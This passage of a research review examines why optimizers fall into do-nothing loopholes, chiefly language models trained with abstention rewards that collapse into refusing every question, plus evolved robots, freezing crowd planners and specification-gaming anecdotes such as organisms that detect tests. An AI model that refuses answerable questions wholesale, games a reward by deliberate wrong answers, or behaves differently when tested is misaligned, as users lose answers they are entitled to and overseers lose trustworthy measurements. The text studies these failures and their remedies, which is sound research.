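The team also measured both forces in the collapsed model. The reward's total push on its parameters was 0, compared with 108 in the control run, and the anchor's push on the decision to answer was below 0.0000000002. An exact 0 is plausible because, at these probabilities, the batch they tested probably contained no answers.

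A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model also collapsed within ten steps. This version was more cautious at the start, answering only 51 per cent of the questions it was able to answer when it could abstain, so a collapse doesn't require an overconfident model. In the matching control run, that share rose to 93 per cent in the same ten steps.

The 7B model's chance of answering stayed near 1 in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps, then the model began answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0, but the average was 0.65, so it still refused many of these questions. The recovery shows that total refusal did not maximize the score, which makes this case (c). This may not help a designer much, because many training runs in this section lasted a few hundred steps or fewer, and the 1.5B model hadn't recovered after 8,000.

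Che and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, all the questions had short answers, and the team built the training mixtures to meet the first condition. They didn't test refusals that a model writes in its own words, although Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse without a special first token. The proof for full language models assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary model. The experiments suggest the collapse can happen without that assumption, but they don't show how common it is.

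Whether a model meets the first condition depends on the questions and the penalty. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 models had negative scores on AA-Omniscience with a penalty of λ = 1, which suggests that training them on such questions would initially push them towards refusal. At the same penalty, the best models of late 2026 would gain points by answering every question on that benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 59 per cent right, so it would score at least 18 even if all its other answers were wrong. With a penalty of 10, it could lose points by answering everything.

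### Training that did not collapse

The three-way reward has also worked well. TruthRL, a method from 2025, combines GRPO with this reward at λ = 1, and Pan and colleagues credit it with reducing hallucinations by 19.1 per cent. They also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions, as a comparison for their own method, TIAR. The model still answered about 67 to 73 per cent of AbstentionBench's answerable questions correctly, depending on which of the paper's two averages is used. The batch size was 64, the same as in the run by Gao and colleagues that ended in total refusal, so the reward and batch size alone don't determine the outcome.

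Che and colleagues argue that the results of TruthRL and TIAR are compatible with theirs. The training questions may not have met the first condition, especially if the designers selected them carefully or supplied documents that contained the answers. Both methods also use λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Finally, a rising mean reward doesn't rule out a collapse, as the first section explained.

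The first of these arguments is plausible, but Che and colleagues don't report checking it on the original training questions. The last is a useful warning about training curves, but it can't account for the models that kept answering most questions correctly after training.

Mohamadi and colleagues provide a better test because they varied the penalty. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the three-way reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which ask which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. At λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easy ones. Its error rate fell from about 15 per cent with no penalty to below 2 per cent.

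Higher penalties brought the model closer to refusing everything. At λ = 10, the share of easy puzzles it refused rose to 97 per cent around step 80, then fell to 10 per cent by step 300, while the model kept refusing more than 95 per cent of the hard ones. At λ = 20, it ended up refusing every puzzle, easy or hard.

The model that collapsed into refusing every puzzle at λ = 20 could have scored much higher. When Mohamadi and colleagues used a penalty of 20 to score the model trained at λ = 10, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while refusing everything would have earned 0. The two models were the same size and had trained on the same puzzles. The collapse is an example of case (c), though the three-way reward succeeded in the study overall.

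These results roughly fit the first condition. The model trained without a penalty solved 84 per cent of the puzzles, so answering everything would lose points only above λ = 84/16, or about 5. The models trained at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 learned to abstain selectively, while the problem appeared at 10 and 20. This comparison is rough because the models were probably less accurate early in training.

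The competition mathematics experiment from the previous section fits less well. Its model was right 88.6 per cent of the time and would lose points by answering everything at λ = 10, but training at that penalty led it to abstain on only 34 per cent of problems. Meeting the first condition therefore doesn't guarantee a collapse, possibly because this model could work on a problem before deciding whether to answer, whereas the Qwen2.5 models had to decide on their first token.

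### Setting the reward for refusing by hand

The simplest repair is to make refusing less attractive. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and tried several rewards for abstaining. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 4 billion:

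| Reward for abstaining | 2B correct | 2B abstains | 4B correct | 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Neither model abstained at −0.5. This is the right policy, because a random guess among four options also averages −0.5.

At a reward of 0, the smaller model abstained nearly five times as often as the larger one, which again fits the first condition. When the models had to answer every question before training, the smaller one got 46.8 per cent right and lost points on average, while the larger one got 67.5 per cent right and gained points.

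When the reward for refusing was +0.3, the smaller model refused every question, which scored nearly as well as the best policy it had shown. The policy it learned when the reward for refusing was 0 would have earned about 0.32 points per question under the +0.3 reward, compared with 0.30 for refusing everything. The test set had only about 100 questions, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

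A reward value that works in one setting can fail in another. On mathematics problems with a reward of −0.25, the smaller model never abstained after training, because it had almost never done so before and training had nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, before training it with the same reward. After this, it abstained on 81 per cent of the problems and answered fewer than 9 per cent correctly.

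A small reward for refusing can make a model refuse almost every question, even when wrong answers carry no penalty. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When a correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, the model reached 49.3 per cent accuracy. When refusing earned 0.05 points, the trained model refused 99.9 per cent of the questions, although answering could have earned nearly ten times as much on average.

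Group normalisation may explain why such a small reward was enough. In a group with six wrong answers scored 0 and two refusals scored 0.05, the advantages are the same as in the first example, −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for each refusal. An untrained search agent probably produces many groups like this. When Zhang and colleagues first taught the model to search by imitating a stronger one, the refusal rate was only 24 per cent with a fixed reward of 0.2. Starting from a competent policy therefore helps here, as it does for the self-driving cars in the first section.

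*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) makes the reward for refusing depend on whether the question has an answer. The model loses 1 point for refusing an answerable question, but nothing for a wrong answer. On an unanswerable question, it gets 0.3 for refusing, or 1 if it also identifies what is missing. About 30 per cent of the training questions are unanswerable, so a model that refuses everything averages at most −0.4, excluding points for correct formatting.

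This removes the incentive to refuse everything, but it requires a label for every question. It also encourages the model to guess when a question has an answer it doesn't know, so it can't replace a penalty for confident mistakes.

### Rewards that track what the model knows

KARL instead uses the model's own responses to decide when to reward abstaining. If at least one response in a group is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, and gives +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong answers and abstentions. If none is correct, it gives +1 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers.

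In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, this reward changes the advantage of abstaining from +0.71 to −0.38. But in a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantages remain −0.58 for wrong answers and +1.73 for abstentions. Groups like the second cause the abstention trap, so this reward isn't enough on its own to prevent it.

Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on training. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question. When they used KARL's reward alone from the start, Llama answered 36.0 per cent of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0 per cent, almost the same as with the plain three-way reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started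 again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

KARL can also treat a question as one the model knows when the model only guessed correctly. A model that gets a question right 10 per cent of the time has a 57 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If it gets at least one, KARL penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. This may be one reason both models made more errors with KARL than with the plain three-way reward.

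TIAR uses the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct, p, rather than whether at least one is correct. The variable abstention score from the previous section is then 1 − 2p. Pan and colleagues found that putting this score directly into GRPO weakened the signal for correct answers by raising the group average. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer's advantage would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. TIAR therefore calculates the ordinary advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions.

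This keeps the correct answer's advantage at 2.12 and raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.71 to 1.37. In a group with no correct answers, the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. TIAR discourages unnecessary refusals on easy questions but encourages refusal more strongly on hard ones, so it is unlikely to prevent the abstention trap for a model that is usually wrong.

TIAR's measured benefit is also small. It had a better F1 for abstention than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to chance, and average accuracy was almost the same.

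AWA-RL, Zhang and colleagues' method, estimates how often the model can answer each question before this training begins. If the model succeeds with probability p, refusing earns 1 − p^γ, where a "courage" setting γ between 0 and 1 makes refusing less attractive. With γ = 0.2, refusing is worth about 0.21 when p is 0.3, so answering is better. When p is 0.05, refusing is worth about 0.45, so refusing is much better. The method also lowers the reward for refusing whenever the model refuses more often than these estimates predict. Refusing everything therefore eventually earns a negative reward, which directly counters a collapse.

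The table compares AWA-RL with fixed rewards, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No search training | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| No search training | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Already taught to search | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
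| Already taught to search | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Already taught to search | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL lowered the accuracy of the model that could already search by 2.3 percentage points, but avoided errors on about 16 per cent of the questions. It also beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both accuracy and reliability. The designer still has to choose γ, and a poor choice can remove many correct answers without causing a total collapse. At γ = 1, the model without search training answered only 32.2 per cent of questions correctly.

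AWA-RL has the strongest evidence of the three that it prevents a collapse, because a fixed reward failed completely in the same setting. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on one model and one kind of task. They also warn that a model trained this way may refuse more questions about minority cultures or less common languages, because its knowledge of them tends to be weaker.

### Deciding whether to refuse after training

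Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. When people use the system, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold.

Training rewards the confidence report with a version of the Brier score:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, reporting a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, reporting 1 scores 0.70, and reporting 0 scores 0.30. The model therefore scores best by reporting its true chance of being right.

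This reward still pushes the model's report towards the true chance when the report is at an extreme. If the model reports 0 when its true chance is 0.7, the push towards a higher report is 2 × (0.7 − 0) = 1.4. This calculation doesn't include the slope that weakened the other two forces.

The Brier score also has a degenerate optimum if it is the only reward. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports this honestly scores 0.76 on average. If it deliberately gave wrong answers and reported a confidence of 0, it would score 1. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding more than 1 point for a correct answer. With a bonus of 2, the honest model scores 0.8 + 0.76 = 1.56 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still scores 1.

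Training the 1.5B model this way on the same mixture that had caused the collapse raised coverage from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy. For both models, a simple formula calculated the confidence from the model's internal state. The experiments didn't test whether a model can learn to state reliable confidence in words.

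*Knowing When to Quit* also separates the decision to refuse from the model's training. After each token, a small added network estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the system stops when this estimate falls below a chosen threshold. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, Phi-3 got 16 per cent right when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90 per cent of its answers, 64 per cent of the rest were correct, compared with 34 per cent for other methods at the same abstention rate. A threshold that is too high can still withhold good answers, but lowering it restores them without retraining.

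An adjustable threshold is a practical advantage over the three-way reward, which builds one penalty into the model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one mathematics model to adjust to the penalty given in each question. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

Their results also include the main evidence against confidence reports. On the mathematics problems, they compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence in words. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every nonzero penalty, especially the large ones. None of those models had collapsed, so the comparison doesn't test the problem that Che and colleagues address. It does suggest that the three-way reward, if training with it doesn't cause a collapse, may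 lead to better decisions than stated confidence does.

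## Why do these loopholes recur across optimizers?

Training in small steps can leave a language model refusing everything. Evolutionary algorithms and planners don't train that way, but they also produce robots and programs that do as little as possible. Collision penalties are the closest comparison, because they affect all three kinds of optimizer similarly.

### One penalty, three optimizers

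Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved small neural networks to steer Khepera, a real two-wheeled robot 55 mm wide, around a narrow corridor. They scored each network with this formula:

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. All three lie between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to some invented readings, first in full and then with one term missing:

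| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Full score | Without the speed term | Without the steering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Drives laps | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Driving laps scores highest under the full formula. Standing still would score highest without the speed term V, and spinning would score highest without the term for driving straight. Floreano and Mondada don't say that they included speed to stop the robot from standing still; this is an inference from the formula.

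Even with the speed term, the best robots in the first generations moved forward at only about 2 mm per second, less than their own width in a 24-second trial, and most of the others spun in place. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Their motors could reach 80 mm per second, but they never went faster than 48, because the sensors updated only every 0.3 seconds and a faster robot would often have crashed. With speed rewarded, the collision term slowed the robots down but didn't stop them.

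*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner guiding a robot through a crowd finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot halts or makes needless detours. According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), such a planner minimises the length of the path plus penalties for colliding with people. It predicts where everyone will walk and searches for the path with the lowest total, without learning from earlier trips.

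Trautman shows that perfect predictions wouldn't stop a planner from freezing if it treats people as obstacles that never make room. As more people fill a fixed area, even the best path's score worsens without limit. Real people step aside for each other, so a feasible path usually exists. Many researchers had instead blamed freezing on uncertain predictions, since the area a person might occupy grows the further ahead the planner looks.

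Suppose a planner picks the option with the lowest expected total, counting 1 point per metre of path, 1,000 for a collision and 20 for waiting until the crowd clears. If it predicts that people will hold their course, a 10-metre path might carry a 3 per cent risk of collision and total 10 + 30 = 40 points, so the robot waits. If it predicts that they will step aside, the risk might be 0.5 per cent and the total 10 + 5 = 15 points, so the robot goes, even though the collision penalty is the same.

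Freezing is therefore closest to case (b), where doing nothing is best only at the agent's present skill, if that skill includes the planner's model of people. It is not case (a), where doing nothing is the true maximum. A more thorough search with the same model would still freeze. Trautman built a planner that predicts the robot's and the people's movements jointly, and tested it against others in 488 runs in a university dining hall. With nearly one person per square metre, its most complete version did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so excessive caution didn't make the robot safe.

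For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from earlier sections, which described the motionless self-driving car that Knox and colleagues warn about and the legged robots in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that halt in front of obstacles. But learned policies don't always freeze. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to get a robot moving again, because that policy accounts for how people and the robot adjust to each other.

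These cases show that a collision penalty can favour inaction in very different systems. We can't infer a common cause from them, because the robots, surroundings and penalty sizes all differ. Four explanations are plausible, and each fits some cases better than others.

### The score contains the loophole

If doing nothing maximizes a score, any optimizer good enough to find the maximum will do nothing. This explains case (a) and predicts that stronger optimizers will exploit a loophole more reliably, as exact search did when it returned empty translations that beam search had missed.

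Lens design provides another example, although the result isn't a do-nothing behaviour. Lehman and colleagues recount that an earlier article used an optimization algorithm to identify two families of lens systems as probably the best possible. Gagné and colleagues then used evolution to find a design that was twice as good. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification didn't rule out such a lens, and the earlier search hadn't found this design.

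An optimizer can exploit a loophole only if it can produce the necessary behaviour. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

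Every entry competed for the same wins, and most of the others were ordinary search programs. The evolved player encoded its moves in an unusual way that let it specify very distant squares. A program that considered only squares near the existing pieces would never have found the trick, however deeply it searched. Similarly, a learning algorithm that controls a body of fixed shape can't turn it into a tower.

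A flawed score also can't explain why an optimizer settles on doing nothing when another policy would score higher. A strong optimizer should then abandon the do-nothing policy, as Khepera's evolution did within 50 generations.

### Doing nothing is easy to find

Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolution often exploits loopholes because they are "functionally simpler" than the intended task. They don't measure simplicity, but a small example shows how it could matter. Suppose a robot's controller has ten on-off settings, including a power switch, and the robot walks only if all ten are right. Half of all possible controllers leave the power off, so the robot stands still, while only 1 in 1,024 makes it walk.

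A search that tries 100 random controllers will almost certainly find one that stands still, but has only a 9 per cent chance of finding one that walks. With 5,000 tries, that chance rises to 99 per cent. If walking scores higher, a search that keeps the best controller will then switch to it. The simplicity of inaction can therefore explain why an optimizer finds it first, in any of the three cases, but not why the optimizer stays there. Stronger optimizers should pass through this stage sooner.

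An exception occurs when the loophole and the intended solution tie for the top score. In GenProg's case, an empty list scored as well as a correctly sorted one, so a more powerful version of the same search would still have stopped at the empty list if it had found that first.

Lehman and colleagues include two cases that fit this explanation well. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. These solutions made the simulator calculate a force too large for it to store, which it sometimes recorded as zero, so the aircraft seemed to experience very little stress.

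In another experiment, simulated agents had to learn to tell food from poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had alternated food and poison, so an agent could score well by eating every second object. The trick stopped working once the order was random.

But some loopholes are complicated. Ofria's digital organisms had to recognise when they were being tested and stop replicating only then, which is harder than always replicating slowly. Simplicity explains standing still, stopping at once and returning nothing better than it explains reward hacking in general.

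### The hot stove effect

A learner can also avoid a good option because its early attempts went badly. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may keep away from it even when it is cold, and never find out that it is safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and use it to explain why people and organisations avoid risks and resist change. Learning and competitive selection both repeat whatever has worked, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

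Suppose an agent can stand still for 0 points or attempt a task that gives +5 half the time and −3 half the time. Attempts are worth 1 point on average, so it should keep trying. But if agents continue only while their average score so far is above zero, half of them give up after one attempt. Another eighth get +5, −3 and −3, then give up. These agents now believe that the task loses points, and they never collect the evidence that would correct them. An agent that starts with a run of good luck overestimates the task, but it keeps trying and so corrects its estimate.

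*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when a learner still chooses a disliked option, but less often. Its pessimistic beliefs become more accurate, but more slowly than its optimistic ones. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate an option's value in this setting.

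An agent that improves with practice can learn to avoid an option even without bad luck. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) compare options that start well and get worse with options that start badly and get better, with equal expected values. Even a rational learner that plans ahead and explores optimally learns to prefer the ones that start well.

The warehouse robot from the first section shows why quitting can be rational. It loses 10 points per trip today but could earn 7.5 per trip after enough practice. If it improves steadily over 200 trips, it loses a net 250 points during that practice and needs 34 more trips to earn them back. A robot with fewer than 234 trips ahead of it should therefore stay in its dock. A designer usually cares only about the finished robot and would accept those losses in a simulator. But a learner that counts its training rewards like any others can quit to avoid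 them.

The hot stove effect explains how case (b) turns into case (c), where learning gets stuck although better behaviour is possible. A stronger optimizer may be more or less prone to this effect, depending on what makes it stronger. Broader exploration helps, but a learner that adapts faster or remembers its failures more reliably may abandon a promising option sooner. Denrell and March conclude that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, although it also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

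Selection can produce the same effect in evolution. A walking design that falls over at first leaves few descendants, so later generations have little chance to improve it. But the hot stove effect can't explain the freezing planner, which plans each trip from scratch, or the empty translation, which exact search finds without trial and error. A planner that learned about people from its own trips could have the problem, because if it always stopped, it would get no data on whether they would have stepped aside.

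### Losing the signal that leads back

A learner can get stuck even when its estimates are correct. In the collapse that Che and colleagues analyse, the training signal towards answering weakens as the model answers less. Their proof covers a learner that follows the exact average score, so unlucky samples can't be the cause.

A common way to keep a learner exploring is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the push from this bonus also fades as the model approaches total refusal, so it can't reliably prevent the collapse.

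This is case (c), and a learner with a separate answering parameter v for each question avoids it under the same reward. Che and colleagues prove that each v settles at

v* = v₀ + m/β

where v₀ is its starting value, m is the average score for answering and β is the strength of the anchor to the original model. With v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01, a question worth 0.4 points settles at 42, so the model always answers it. A question worth −0.8 settles at −78, so the model always refuses it. The model makes the wrong choice only on questions worth between −0.02 and 0, which it still tends to answer.

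The same reward can therefore produce selective answering in one learner and total refusal in another. A simulation by Che and colleagues shows this with a smaller change. The simulated model shares its parameters across questions, and a wrong answer costs 4.5 points. One version has the usual anchor, which compares the two models' output probabilities. The other has an anchor that penalises changes to the parameters themselves, so its pull doesn't fade. The table shows the share of questions that each version answers after training:

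| How well the model can tell easy questions from hard ones | Best possible policy | Usual anchor | Parameter anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderately | 25.9% | 0% | 23.4% |
| Well | 46.9% | 0% | 46.8% |

The reward for each answer is the same throughout. Changing only the anchor rescues nearly all the worthwhile answers in the last row but none in the first. Standard training doesn't use the parameter anchor, and in the simulation it worked only by letting the parameters grow very large.

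The algorithm also affects how quickly the model collapses. While answers are still fairly common, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the average loss shrink roughly as 1/t² instead of 1/t, so the model approaches total refusal sooner.

A stronger learner doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since the 7B model collapsed as quickly as the 1.5B model and recovered only thousands of steps later. Vanishing gradients also can't explain why planners freeze, because planners don't use gradients to adjust parameters. Evolutionary search loses its signal in a different way, when all the designs in a population score the same and selection has no basis for favoring any of them.

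### Famous failures are a selected sample

Loopholes may also seem more widespread than they are, because people collect surprising cases. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't ask for experiments in which a simple score worked as intended.

The collection therefore can't show how often loopholes occur. The 90 submissions could have come from 9,000 experiments if 1 per cent produced a story worth sending, or from 180 if half did. Flawed scores are also only one of four categories in the 32 published stories, alongside software bugs, results that exceeded expectations and results that resembled living things.

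Selective reporting can also hide failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers often treat a loophole as a nuisance, fix it and leave it out of their papers. Floreano and Mondada's fitness function includes speed, but the published formula doesn't show whether they added it because the robots stood still in an earlier attempt, because they foresaw the problem, or because they wanted a fast robot. Journals may therefore understate how common loopholes are, while collections of anecdotes may overstate it.

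The same bias affects comparisons between optimizers. The examples of Tetris, the refusing language model and the evolved tower are memorable partly because they are so different. One striking failure from each field shows that all these methods can fail, but not whether they fail equally often or for the same reason. The failures could also be similar because designers tend to score the same easily measured quantities, such as collisions, errors and height.

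### Holding the score fixed

A better test would have several optimizers maximize the same score. The lens problem and the noughts and crosses tournament come close, but the programs in the tournament differed in the moves they could make as well as in how they searched. Che and colleagues held the reward fixed in their simulation, but compared only variants of one kind of learner. None of these studies compares evolution, planning and reinforcement learning on one task with the same possible behaviours.

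Such an experiment could use a simulated robot that earns 10 points for crossing a busy corridor, loses K points for a collision, which ends the attempt, and scores 0 for standing still. Suppose that a beginner collides on half of its attempts and the best possible controller on 2 per cent. The value of an attempt is then 5 − 0.5K for the beginner and 9.8 − 0.02K for the expert:

| Penalty K | Beginner | Expert | Standing still is |
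|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 9.7 | never best |
| 100 | −45 | 7.8 | best only for a beginner |
| 1,000 | −495 | −10.2 | always best |

The task has to be small enough for the experimenters to calculate the best policy exactly, because otherwise they can't tell an optimizer that has found the maximum from one that is stuck. They would then run random search, evolution, reinforcement learning and a planner on the same robot, with the same range of movements and the same number of simulated steps. Each method would need many runs with different random seeds, and the results should include every run.

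At a penalty of 1,000, every competent optimizer should end up standing still, so the result would say little about the cause. The explanations make different predictions at a penalty of 100, where crossing is best but a beginner loses points by trying:

| Explanation | Which optimizers end up standing still? | What should get them moving? |
|---|---|---|
| The score contains the loophole | None that can find the maximum | No change needed |
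| Doing nothing is easy to find | Those that stop searching early | A longer search |
| Hot stove effect | Those that learn from their own attempts | Making them keep crossing during training |
| Lost signal | Learners that adjust shared parameters in small steps | Separate parameters for each kind of crossing |

Testing for a lost signal requires both quiet and crowded crossings, so that losses on the crowded ones can stop the robot from attempting the quiet ones. The experimenters could also give a stuck learner the exact average score for crossing. Correcting its estimate should get it moving if the hot stove effect was the cause, but the learner would still change very slowly if the signal had faded.

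The planner needs a separate test because its behaviour depends on its forecast. The experimenters could give it a correct model of the people in the corridor, then one in which nobody steps aside. If it crosses with the first model and freezes with the second, the forecast causes the freezing, since the score and the search are the same in both tests.
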